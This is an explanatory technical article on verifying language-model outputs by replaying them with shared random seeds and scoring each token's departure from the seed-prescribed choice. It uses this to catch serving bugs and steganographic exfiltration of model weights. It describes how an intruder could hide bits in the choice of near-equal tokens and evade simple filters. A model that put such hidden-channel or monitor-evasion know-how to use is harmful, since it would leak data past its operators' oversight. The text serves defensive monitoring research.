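# Verifiable temperature sampling: shared seeds, replay checks and the detection of hidden information in model outputs

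## How a language model draws a token, and why anyone would check the draw

Verifiable temperature sampling is a method for checking that a piece of text came from the language model and settings that its supplier claims. A chatbot asked the same question twice gives two different answers, because the software that runs the model draws each piece of the answer at random. If a second party runs the same model on the same question, they also get a different answer, and comparing the two can't show whether anyone made a mistake or tampered with the first. But if both parties use the same random numbers, the second run should reproduce the first almost exactly, and any remaining differences are evidence of a possible mistake or tampering.

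### Logits, temperature and the draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. From the text so far the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

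Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 71, 26 and 3.5 per cent at $T = 1$, 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent at $T = 0.5$, and 55, 33 and 12 per cent at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. At $T = 0$ the software skips the draw and picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

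A large vocabulary has a long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. Each is very improbable, but one of them would still be drawn now and then, so most services cut off the tail before drawing. Top-k filtering keeps only the $k$ tokens with the largest logits. Top-p filtering keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in descending order until their combined probability reaches $p$. In the example at $T = 1$, a $p$ of 0.95 removes the third token, since the first two already cover 96.5 per cent, and the software rescales those two to 73 and 27 per cent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values of $p$ for the company's Claude models.

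The computer then draws a token using a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that takes a seed, which is a starting number, and a counter, such as the token's position in the response. The same seed and counter always produce the same output. A fixed rule turns that output into a choice of token; in many serving programs, the rule adds random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the logits. Once the logits, settings and seed are fixed, only one token can come next.

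### Step-by-step generation and prefill

A model generates text one token at a time. The software appends each drawn token to the text and runs the model again, so it can't compute the hundredth token until it has drawn the ninety-ninth. This uses the hardware inefficiently, because at every step the processor fetches a large store of intermediate results from memory to compute a single new token.

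Once a text is finished, all its tokens are known, so a model can compute the logits at every position in one parallel pass, each from the tokens before it. This pass is called prefill, and services routinely use it to process a user's prompt before generation begins. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put its throughput at three to five times that of step-by-step generation; Rinberg and colleagues give three to ten times. Checking a text therefore takes less computing than generating it.

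### Why a plausible answer proves little

A check involves a provider, whose machines generate the response, and a verifier, who recomputes it on a trusted copy of the model to find out whether the provider used the agreed model, numerical precision and sampling settings. The two can be strangers, as when a customer checks a company that sells access to a freely downloadable model, or two departments of one firm. The verifier needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), so if the developer keeps them secret, only the developer can run the check.

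Without control over the random numbers, the verifier can tell little from a token about how it was chosen. In the three-token example, at $T = 1$ and without filtering, an honest provider returns the second token 26 per cent of the time. A provider that runs a cheaper, compressed copy of the model returns it at nearly the same rate, and an intruder who wants that token can pick it directly.

Looking at many tokens together is of limited help. A natural statistic is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the verifier's probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues showed how to defeat it. They quantised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, storing its numbers in fewer bits to cut costs. They then adjusted the temperature until the average cross-entropy matched that of the original, and detectors based on cross-entropy did little better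 than guessing. More elaborate tests compare the whole distribution of a provider's outputs with a reference. One of them needs about 100 reference completions for every prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues note that its designers reported it could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit copy of a model from the original. Tests of this kind can only establish that the outputs look right as a group, and the provider can still choose among the very many sets of outputs that do.

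Other kinds of evidence have drawbacks, which Karvonen and colleagues also survey. Cryptographic proofs can establish that a computation ran as claimed, but one recent system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, or about nine days for a 300-token answer. Fingerprints of the model's internal state take far less computation, but they show only that the correct model would reach that state when reading the text. A dishonest provider could therefore write any text, run the correct model over it in a prefill pass and submit valid fingerprints.

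Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, and customers of open models can make spot checks this way, although repeated runs can still differ, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. But most production traffic runs at higher temperatures, and a provider that wanted to cheat could use the full model for temperature-zero requests and the degraded one for all others.

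### Two faults of 2025

The first reason to check the draw is that sampling bugs can lower output quality. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new token-selection code on Google's TPU chips. The change exposed a bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k filtering, which sometimes removed the most probable token, though top-k should always keep it. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, about ten days after deployment, and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that were consistent with the same bug.

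The company's tests had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated wrong token. Early user complaints did not stand out from normal feedback. A separate bug in the same weeks put Thai and Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Karvonen and colleagues treat the two as one bug, but Anthropic lists them separately, with different causes.

The other case involved many providers. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, so any company may download it and sell access. Its developer, Moonshot AI, complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. It published a benchmark that compares a vendor's copy with the developer's own service, focusing on tool calls, where a model hands a task to outside software such as a search engine. Some vendors reached only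 61 to 72 per cent similarity, according to Karvonen and colleagues. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* defines the benchmark's main similarity measure as an F1 score, which combines the share of the developer's tool calls that the vendor's copy also made with the share of the vendor's calls that the developer's service also made.

A score like that is a rough measure. Even the developer's two official services differed slightly, with 1,286 successful tool calls from one and 1,301 from the other in 4,000 requests each. Those counts come from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. On his first attempt, only 218 of more than 1,200 expected calls succeeded. The benchmark showed that something was badly wrong but didn't identify the cause, and he traced most of the loss to errors in how the software formatted the prompt.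 After the repairs, his copy scored 83.57 per cent, which gives some idea of how far the weakest vendors fell below a reasonably sound installation.

Sampling settings cause similar trouble. Moonshot AI's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that people had reported to misused settings. The company responded by forcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the model's thinking mode. It also found widespread differences between its own service and those of third parties. A customer who gets a poor answer from a third-party service cannot tell whether the model is weak or the provider runs it badly.

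### Messages in the choice of tokens

The second reason is security. Suppose an intruder controls a machine that serves a model. The machine holds the model's weights, which may be very valuable. The company can watch or throttle most of the ways out of its data centre, but it still has to send text to customers. Where two tokens are about equally likely, the intruder can send one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account can read the bits, while the text looks normal to everyone else. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material like this is called steganography. The message could be the weights, but Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, also mention private prompts and arbitrary data. They concede that an operator can monitor this channel and limit its rate but never close it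 completely, since a server that returned no tokens would be useless.

Simple filters do not stop such an intruder. Rinberg and colleagues consider one that searches for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits, and another that flags text to which a reference model assigns a low overall probability. An intruder who chooses only among likely tokens passes both. In their example, the model is one terabyte and outgoing traffic is about a terabyte per day, so the intruder could copy out the whole model in roughly a day. This is a worst case, because text that still reads normally can hold fewer hidden bits than its total size.

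Checking for security differs from checking for quality because, unlike a bug, an intruder who knows how the check works can shape the message to evade it. The machinery is nearly the same, though, and Rinberg and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, because a company that builds the system to guard against theft also gets a tool for finding its own faults.

### Share the seed, replay, measure the departures

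The method removes most of the freedom that sampling leaves to the provider. The provider and verifier share the seed, so both know the random numbers behind every draw. After the provider generates a response as usual, the verifier replays it by running the prompt and response through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass. The verifier then applies the same settings and seed at each position to find the token the provider should have returned. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. A few fail to match even when both sides are honest, because rounding errors shift the logits slightly between machines, so the verifier cannot treat a single mismatch as proof of anything. Instead, it measures how far each token departs from the one the seed determines. Honest mismatches should mostly be small, while a wrong model, a broken filter or a hidden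 message should, over enough tokens, produce mismatches that are too large or too frequent.

Two papers with four authors in common (Adam Karvonen, Daniel Reuter, Roy Rinberg and Keri Warr) developed the idea concurrently in November 2025. Karvonen and colleagues focused on quality, testing whether replay could expose quantised models, wrong settings and simulated bugs. They also released code that works with vLLM. To address the theft of model weights, Rinberg and colleagues used the same kind of score to bound how much an intruder could hide in the output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues have since combined Rinberg and colleagues' score with Karvonen and colleagues' analysis of honest mismatches in a monitor that gathers evidence over many responses.

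## Making the draw depend on a shared seed

A replay works only if the seed determines every random choice in a response and the verifier knows the rule that turns random numbers into tokens. Most serving programs use one of two rules. According to Rinberg and colleagues, Ollama (a program for running models on one's own machine) and Hugging Face's model library use inverse transform sampling, while vLLM uses Gumbel-max sampling. A given token has the same chance of selection under both rules, but the rules use random numbers differently, so the same seed will often produce different tokens.

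### Inverse transform sampling

This method divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. The program draws one number, $u$, uniformly at random from the line and returns the token whose interval contains it.

```
inverse_transform(logits, T, seed, position):
    p = softmax(filter(logits / T))
    u = uniform_number(seed, position)     # between 0 and 1
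    total = 0
    for each token i, in vocabulary order:
        total = total + p[i]
        if total > u: return i
```

Here `filter` stands for top-k and top-p, which remove tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, so their probabilities become zero.

For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, the softmax at temperature 1 without filtering gives them probabilities of about 0.490, 0.401 and 0.109. On the interval from 0 to 1, A covers 0 to 0.490, B covers 0.490 to 0.891, and C covers the rest. If the seed yields $u = 0.60$, the program returns B, and any verifier who computes the same probabilities and the same $u$ also gets B.

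The two sides also have to list the tokens in the same order. If the order were reversed, C would cover the line from 0 to 0.109, B from 0.109 to 0.510, and A the rest, so a draw of 0.60 would select A.

### Gumbel-max sampling

Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit and returns the token with the largest sum. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, and a program can compute each one from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 with the formula $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$. About 97 per cent of the results lie between −1.5 and 4, so the noise can easily lift a token above one whose logit is one unit higher, but very rarely above one whose logit is ten units higher.

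```
gumbel_max(logits, T, seed, position):
    z = filter(logits / T)
    for each token i in the vocabulary:
        g[i] = gumbel_number(seed, position, i)
    return the token i with the largest z[i] + g[i]
```

Suppose the seed yields noise of 0.10 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.90 for C. B wins again, 0.15 ahead of A:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Interval for $u$ | Gumbel noise | Logit plus noise |
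|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.490 | 0 to 0.490 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.401 | 0.490 to 0.891 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.891 to 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

It isn't obvious that this procedure selects A 49 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 11 per cent, but the proof is short. Write $z_i$ for the logit divided by the temperature and $E_i$ for $e^{-g_i}$. From the formula for $g$, $E_i$ equals $-\ln u$, which is an exponential random variable, the usual model for the time until a random event. The token with the largest $z_i + g_i$ is also the token with the smallest $E_i / e^{z_i}$. Each of these quotients behaves like the waiting time for an alarm clock that goes off at random, at an average rate of $w_i = e^{z_i}$. The chance that clock $i$ goes off before all the others is

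$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-w_j t}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which is the softmax probability of token $i$.

A program may also add the noise to $\log p_i$, which differs from $z_i$ by the same constant for every token, so the winner is the same. The paper by Rinberg and colleagues correctly adds the noise to $\log p$ in its text, but its pseudocode mistakenly adds it to $p$. In the example, that would give sums of 0.59, 0.85 and 1.01 and select C. Over many draws, C would come up 26 per cent of the time instead of 11. With a real vocabulary, the choice would be close to uniform over all the tokens and the output would be gibberish, because probabilities differ by at most 1 while the noise ranges over several units. The error seems confined to that listing, as the paper's scoring algorithm adds the noise to the logits.

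vLLM implements the race between clocks almost literally. Its code divides each probability by an exponential random number and takes the largest quotient. With the example's noise the quotients are 0.54, 0.63 and 0.27, and B wins as before.

Choosing one token this way takes a hundred thousand random numbers, but graphics processors can draw them all in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say the method is preferred in most modern serving programs because it is efficient on this hardware. Another reason, according to a comment in vLLM's code, is that the standard library routine for random selection makes the main processor and the graphics processor wait for each other.

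### Shared noise and slightly different logits

The provider and verifier rarely compute exactly the same logits, so it matters whether shared noise still leads them to the same token when the logits differ a little. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, derived the answer while working on a different problem, how to make a chatbot answer reworded questions consistently. If one side has probabilities $p_i$, the other has $q_i$, and both use the same Gumbel noise, the chance that both select token $k$ is

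$$P(\text{both select } k) = \frac{p_k q_k}{p_k q_k + \sum_{i \neq k} \max(p_i q_k,\; q_i p_k)}.$$

When the two sets of probabilities are identical, the formula reduces to $p_k$, and the two sides always agree. Suppose instead that the provider's machine computes B's logit as 1.81 and the verifier's computes 1.80. Summing the formula over the three tokens gives agreement in 99.8 per cent of draws. With independent noise, the two sides would agree only about 41 per cent of the time.

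A shared uniform number works equally well in this example. However, under inverse transform sampling a small error can swap two tokens next to each other in the vocabulary list, whatever their probabilities, while under Gumbel-max sampling it can only swap tokens whose sums were nearly equal.

### What has to match besides the seed

Two different pseudorandom generators expand the same seed into unrelated sequences. The verifier therefore has to use the provider's generator and assign its numbers to tokens in the same way, so that token 5,000, for example, gets the same number it got from the provider.

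The token's position in the response matters because each position needs fresh noise. If the program reused the same noise throughout, a token that drew a favorable 0.90 would have that advantage at every step, and some words would keep recurring. As de Mijolla and colleagues point out, successive draws have to be independent for the text to follow the model's distribution. The provider and verifier must also number positions from the same starting point. If the provider numbers the first token 0 and the verifier numbers it 1, the verifier will use the wrong noise for the entire response.

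A wrong temperature is harder to notice. With the noise in the example, B wins at every temperature between 0.57 and 2.89, A wins below that range and C wins above it. A verifier who assumed 1.1 when the provider used 1.0 would still compute B here, and would detect the error only at positions where the highest sums are closer together. The programs can apply temperature differently, however. vLLM divides the logits by the temperature, whereas Karvonen and colleagues multiply the noise by it instead. This scales every sum by the same factor, so the winner is the same.

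The order of the filters can change the result. vLLM applies top-k first and then computes top-p on what is left. Suppose $k$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.52 in the example. Top-k removes C, and the shares of A and B rise to 0.55 and 0.45. A's share now exceeds $p$, so top-p removes B and the program has to return A. In the opposite order, A has only 0.49 of the full distribution, so top-p keeps B too, and the seed selects B.

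The same applies to whether filtering comes before or after the division by temperature. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.85 removes C, since A and B together cover 0.89. At temperature 2, they cover only 0.80, so C stays. vLLM divides first. The pseudocode by Karvonen and colleagues filters before it uses the temperature and doesn't specify which probabilities top-p should use. This makes no difference at their reference temperature of 1.0 but would at other values.

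Other settings may change the logits before any of these steps. According to its documentation, vLLM first converts the logits to 32-bit numbers, then restricts them to any list of allowed tokens, excludes forbidden words, applies adjustments such as a bias towards particular tokens, and finally subtracts penalties for repetition. A verifier has to reproduce whichever of these operations the request used.

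### When one side skips a draw

Many random number generators keep an internal state that advances with each draw. With such a generator, the provider and the verifier must draw the same number of times. Rinberg and colleagues note that when top-p leaves only one token, Ollama returns it without drawing a random number. If the verifier's program draws one anyway, its generator is one step ahead of the provider's from then on.

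Suppose the seed yields the uniform numbers 0.60, 0.15, 0.93 and 0.34, that positions 1, 3 and 4 have the probabilities of the example, and that a single token survives at position 2:

| Position | Provider's number | Provider's token | Verifier's number | Verifier's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | B | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | none | the only survivor | 0.15 | the only survivor |
| 3 | 0.15 | A | 0.93 | C |
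| 4 | 0.93 | C | 0.34 | A |

The provider has done nothing wrong, but from position 3 onwards its tokens match the verifier's no more often than if it had used a different seed. This would be common in practice, because a model is often nearly certain of the next token, for example in the middle of a long word.

The verifier could usually stay in step by copying Ollama's rule and skipping the same draws. But a rounding error at the edge of the top-p cut could leave one token on the provider's machine and two on the verifier's. The verifier would then make a draw that the provider skipped, and their random numbers would no longer match for the rest of the replay. It is safer to compute each random number directly from the seed and the position, as Rinberg and colleagues do with a hash function (a procedure that scrambles its input into a fixed-length, random-looking output). The number for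 position 300 then doesn't depend on what happened at the 299 positions before it.

A generator with a state can also stay synchronized if the program draws the same amount of noise at every step, as vLLM does. It gives each seeded request its own generator, and at each step it draws a row of noise with one number for every token in the vocabulary, including those the filters have removed. The removed tokens have probability zero, so their noise can't affect which token is chosen. To replay a response, the verifier starts a fresh generator from the seed and uses the first row for the first token, the second row for the second, and so on.

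Separate generators also keep customers' requests from affecting one another's random numbers. A server processes many requests together in a batch. If they all drew from one generator, the numbers each request received would depend on which other requests were in the batch, and the verifier would have to reconstruct the whole batch to replay a single answer.

### Seeded draws in vLLM and SGLang

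vLLM accepts a seed as an ordinary request setting, which is why Karvonen and colleagues could use it without modifying the program. The seed does change how the program works internally, though. On Nvidia hardware, unseeded requests with top-k or top-p can go through FlashInfer, a library that draws faster because it avoids sorting the logits. FlashInfer doesn't support separate generators, so vLLM switches to its own slower code whenever seeds are present, and it has similar switches for AMD and Intel graphics hardware. Its documentation warns that the two routes are only statistically equivalent and need not return the same tokens. A provider that wanted all its traffic to be open to replay would have to give every request a seed and accept the slower route, where, according to a comment in the code, handling seeded requests one by one can take time.

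The same request seed can produce different noise on different hardware. On most CPUs, vLLM uses the request's generator only to draw a new seed at each step, and a different algorithm then derives each token's noise from that new seed. A verifier who replayed GPU traffic on CPUs to save money, using vLLM's default code, would therefore compare every token with the wrong noise. Both sides also need the same setting for the option that generates more precise, 64-bit noise.

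The vLLM developers have also rewritten the code that runs the model. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a Gumbel-max routine with a stateless generator, which computes each number from its inputs and keeps no running state that could get out of sync. When they published the description, the new version was experimental and off by default, but the developers planned to make it the default soon. Because the new version derives its noise differently, a record of a response has to include the software version along with the seed.

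SGLang, another open-source serving program, also supports seeded sampling. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published in September 2025 by LMSYS, the research group that hosts the project's engineering notes, introduced a sampling function that adds Gumbel noise from a seeded hash function to the logits. It replaced a standard routine whose results depended on the batch. Users can set a seed for each request, and the same inputs and seed then always give the same token at any temperature. The developers wanted researchers to be able to repeat training runs exactly and did not present the function as a defence against dishonest providers, but it also provides what a replay needs from the sampler.

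Two programs that both use Gumbel noise can still differ on every draw if they generate the noise differently. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend that providers adopt a common sampling procedure, or at least offer a standard mode alongside their own. Otherwise the verifier has to write separate code for each provider, which is feasible because the core of a sampler is usually only a few dozen lines long. In their experiments, they replicated vLLM's sampler in Hugging Face's library so that they could compare how the two programs compute logits while keeping the sampling procedure the same. Speculative decoding, which speeds up generation with a second, smaller model, complicates the procedure and needs its own replay rules.

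### What a reader without the seed sees

Text generated with noise fixed in advance is just as random to someone who doesn't know the seed. For that reader, the noise could have taken any value, and averaged over all possible values, Gumbel-max sampling returns each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. De Mijolla and colleagues require their method to meet this condition, and the alarm-clock proof shows why it holds for a single token. It also holds for a whole response because each position gets new noise. Recording a seed therefore doesn't reduce the quality or variety of the text customers receive.

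The guarantee covers one response at a time, and it fails for groups of responses that share a seed. Two identical requests with the same seed get the same answer, apart from rounding errors, and similar requests get answers that are more alike than chance would make them. De Mijolla and colleagues used this effect to make answers to reworded questions more consistent. They had another model reword each of 300 questions, then generated the answers to both versions from the same noise, reusing it across positions by a method that keeps successive draws independent. The answers became more similar in meaning for all four models they tested, and when they also averaged the model's predictions over several rewordings, the gain exceeded 10 per cent in some cases. To keep its answers varied, a service needs a new seed for each request.

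The guarantee also assumes that the reader can't work out the seed. The random number generators in ordinary serving software are designed for good statistical properties, and an attacker may be able to predict their output, so a provider that needs secrecy should derive the noise with a cryptographic function. Whom to trust with choosing or knowing the seed depends on the threat.

Gumbel noise with a secret key is also the basis of a well-known watermark, a hidden statistical mark that identifies text as machine-written. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, described it in a November 2022 lecture that Rinberg and colleagues cite among related work. His rule assigns each token a pseudorandom number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$. This is Gumbel-max sampling in another notation, because the logarithm of $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is $-E_i/p_i$,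 which is largest for the clock that goes off first. The noise in the example comes from the uniform numbers 0.405, 0.529 and 0.666. Aaronson's formula turns them into 0.158, 0.204 and 0.024, so it also selects B.

In the watermark, the numbers depend on a secret key and the few preceding tokens. Anyone with the key can recompute them from the text, without the prompt or the model. The rule favours tokens with a high $r_i$, so the numbers of the chosen tokens tend towards 1 in watermarked text, while they average one half in other text. The difference usually becomes clear over a few hundred tokens. Designers of watermarks want the mark to survive some editing, and they accept that it carries very little information. Rinberg and colleagues put the best schemes at about one bit for each block of text long enough to contain roughly 128 bits of randomness.

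A watermark detector doesn't compute the model's probabilities, so it can't tell which token the model should have returned. If a provider ran a badly compressed copy of the model with the correct key, the text would still carry a valid watermark. A verifier who replays the response can compute the prescribed token, the one the logits and the seed select, at every position.

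## Replaying a response and scoring each token

A verifier who has the prompt, the response, the settings and the seed can generate the response again and compare the two texts, but the comparison is only useful up to the first mismatch. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, one run continues "the cat sat" with "on" and the other with "beside". After that, the two runs are continuing different sentences, so their next tokens will differ even if both machines work perfectly. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest responses, depending on the model, so this method would leave part of many honest responses unchecked.

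### One pass over the recorded text

The verifier therefore has its model compute the logits at each position from the prompt and the provider's earlier tokens, including any that the verifier's own run would not have chosen. This technique is called teacher forcing.

A single prefill pass over the prompt and response returns a row of logits for every position. The row at the last token of the prompt predicts the first token of the response, the row at the first response token predicts the second, and so on. For a Gumbel-max sampler, the rest is a short loop:

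```
replay(prompt, response, T, seed):
    rows = prefill(prompt + response)        # one pass through the model
    for i = 1 to length(response):
        z = filter(the row that predicts response[i])
        sums = z + T * gumbel_noise(seed, i)
        prescribed = the token with the largest sum
        margin[i] = sums[prescribed] - sums[response[i]]
```

The replay tests each position separately, so a wrong token doesn't spoil the comparisons after it. But this also means the score doesn't reflect how much a wrong token matters. If a provider inserts the word "not" into a sentence and then samples the remaining tokens correctly, the replay may show only one mismatch, even though the rest of the answer follows from the inserted word.

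Karvonen and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues both cite Ege Erdil's 2025 analysis of inference economics for the three- to tenfold speed advantage of prefill over generation, and neither group measured it themselves. Their estimates are therefore not independent. Rinberg and colleagues add that the gap widens for long contexts.

Regeneration can still work for short segments. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, proposed that several validators each pick random segments of a response and regenerate only those, giving the model the prompt and the recorded text before each one. In their test with Llama 3, generating a 792-token response took 32.13 seconds and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, which is 12.41 times faster. The check was slower per token (about 0.05 seconds, compared with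 0.04), so the whole saving came from checking less of the text. Checking the last 400 tokens was only 1.62 times faster than generating the full response. Validators also need the same hardware and software as the original generator, because the method compares the regenerated tokens exactly. A prefill pass covers every position, and the scores below can tolerate small differences between machines.

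The replay can happen long after the provider has sent the response. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Karvonen and colleagues describe this as retroactive verification of any logged request. The provider has to keep the record, but it doesn't have to compute anything extra when it generates the response.

### Exact match and the margin score

The simplest score counts matches, giving each token a 1 if it is the prescribed token and a 0 if it isn't. It has no settings to tune, but Karvonen and colleagues call it an inherently worse classifier because it ignores the size of the disagreement. In the three-token example, the sums of logit and noise were 2.10 for A, 2.25 for B and 1.40 for C, so B is the prescribed token. A provider that returned either A or C would score 0, although A's sum is much closer to B's than C's is.

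Their main score, Token-DiFR (short for token divergence from reference), measures this distance:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\hat t$ is the prescribed token, $t^*$ is the token the provider returned, $\ell$ is a logit and $g$ is the seeded noise. Returning B scores 0, A scores 0.15 and C scores 0.85. A verifier without the seed, judging by probability alone, would rank A above B because A is the most probable of the three, even though an honest provider should have returned B.

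The formula multiplies the noise by the temperature and leaves the logits unchanged. Dividing the logits by the temperature would give the same winner but put the margins on a different scale. In the example, at a temperature of 0.5, A wins and B trails by 0.025 under this formula, but by 0.05 if the program divides the logits. Rounding errors arise in the logits, so with unscaled logits an error of 0.01 changes a margin by about 0.01 at any temperature. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this makes scores easy to compare across temperatures. The formula also works at temperature zero, where the noise vanishes and the margin is the difference between two logits. In the example, A would then be the prescribed token, with margins of 0.2 for B and 1.5 for C. The verifier would need neither a seed nor any cooperation from the provider.

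Top-k and top-p require a special rule. If the provider returns a token that the verifier's filters have removed, the token's sum is minus infinity and its margin is infinite. This can happen to an honest provider when rounding moves a token across the edge of the cut. Single tokens usually carry too little information for a verdict, so Karvonen and colleagues average the scores over a batch, and one infinite margin would make the average useless. They therefore cap every margin at a maximum, $\Delta_{\max}$:

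$$\text{score} = \min(\delta, \Delta_{\max})$$

They set the cap at a high percentile of the finite margins in honest runs. Most honest margins are zero, so the choice of percentile matters. For Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia's H200 processors, the 99.9th percentile was 0.12 and the 99.999th was 4.28. In the example, a cap of 0.12 would give A and C the same score, so the verifier would do little more than count mismatches. A cap of 4.28 would leave both margins unchanged. The lower cap generally worked well for finding quantised models, which disturb many tokens slightly. The higher cap was better for finding rare bugs that disturb a few tokens severely. A good choice of cap could cut the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy by more than a factor of five.

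Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also use the term "margin", but for the gap between the two largest sums at a position. This gap indicates how easily a rounding error could have changed the winner, but not how far the returned token's sum was below the winner's. In the example, it is 0.15 whether the provider returns A or C, so it doesn't show that C is the worse mismatch.

### Turning a margin into a likelihood

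A margin of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing how large honest errors are, so Rinberg and colleagues define a fixed-seed likelihood. Suppose an honest machine computed the logits for the same position many times, with the same seed but slightly different rounding. The likelihood of a token is the share of those runs that would return it. Measuring this directly would require many runs for every context, so the verifier runs the model once and represents the errors with a Gaussian (a bell curve).

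Karvonen and colleagues apply the Gaussian to the margin itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(t^*) = \log \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, A's margin is 1.5 standard deviations, and the probability of an error at least that large in the right direction is 6.7 per cent. C's margin is 8.5 standard deviations, for which the probability is about one in $10^{17}$. Only A is therefore plausible as an honest mistake.

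This conclusion depends heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were 0.01, A would be 15 standard deviations away and practically impossible. If it were 1, even C would have a 20 per cent probability. The verifier can estimate $\sigma$ from a small set of honest runs, or try several values and keep the one that best separates honest runs from faulty ones. Rinberg and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1 for their own version of the score.

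Despite its name, the formula doesn't produce real probabilities. The prescribed token always gets one half, however far ahead of the others it is, and the values for A, B and C add up to only 0.57. This doesn't matter when the verifier only needs to rank tokens by how suspicious they are.

Rinberg and colleagues come closer to a real probability by adding an independent error to every logit and estimating how often the returned token would finish first. They draw a random error $x$ for that token. For each competitor, they compute the chance that the competitor's own error is too small to put it in front, multiply these chances together, and average the product over $M$ draws of $x$:

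$$\hat\pi_{t^*} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \prod_{i \neq t^*} F(x_j + s_{t^*} - s_i)$$

This simplified form leaves out the filters. Here $s_i$ is token $i$'s logit plus its scaled noise, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a single error. To save time, the product includes only the tokens with the largest sums. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is about 14 per cent for A, 86 per cent for B and less than one in a billion for C.

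A's likelihood is about twice what the first formula gave because the errors on A and B both contribute to the gap between them. The gap therefore has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.14. A verifier who calibrated $\sigma$ for one formula can't use that value in the other.

The two approaches also treat the filters differently. In the algorithm by Rinberg and colleagues, a draw counts toward the returned token's likelihood if the token's logit, including the error, is above the filter's threshold. A token just below the threshold keeps some likelihood, since a small error could have raised it above. The margin score treats the same token as infinitely far away, so only the cap limits its effect on the score.

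The likelihood version adds little for finding faults. Karvonen and colleagues saw at most modest improvements, mostly for rare bugs, and kept the capped margin as their default because it is simpler. The gain for rare bugs is consistent with how the likelihood penalty grows, which is roughly with the square of the margin when the margin is large. C's margin is less than six times A's, but its log-likelihood is −39, compared with −2.7 for A. Rinberg and colleagues, however, need a likelihood for every token in the vocabulary to limit hidden messages, because they count how many tokens an intruder could send without being flagged.

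### Scoring inverse transform sampling

Under inverse transform sampling there are no sums to compare. The provider returns the token whose interval contains the random number $u$, and rounding errors shift the boundaries of the intervals slightly. It is simpler to leave the boundaries in place and treat $u$ as the uncertain quantity. Both papers centre a Gaussian on $u$ and measure how much of it falls inside the interval of the returned token. If that interval runs from $a$ to $b$, the score is

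$$\log\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-u}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-u}{\sigma}\right) + \varepsilon\right)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero. The standard deviation is now on the scale of probabilities instead of logits. Karvonen and colleagues note that $\sigma$ or the scores may need rescaling before a verifier can use one classifier at several temperatures, because temperature changes how strongly a logit error affects a probability.

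In the example, $u$ was 0.60 and B's interval ran from 0.490 to 0.891. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 1.4 per cent of the Gaussian falls in A's interval and about three parts in a billion in C's. The table below gives all the scores for the example, with probabilities instead of their logarithms and $\varepsilon$ left out:

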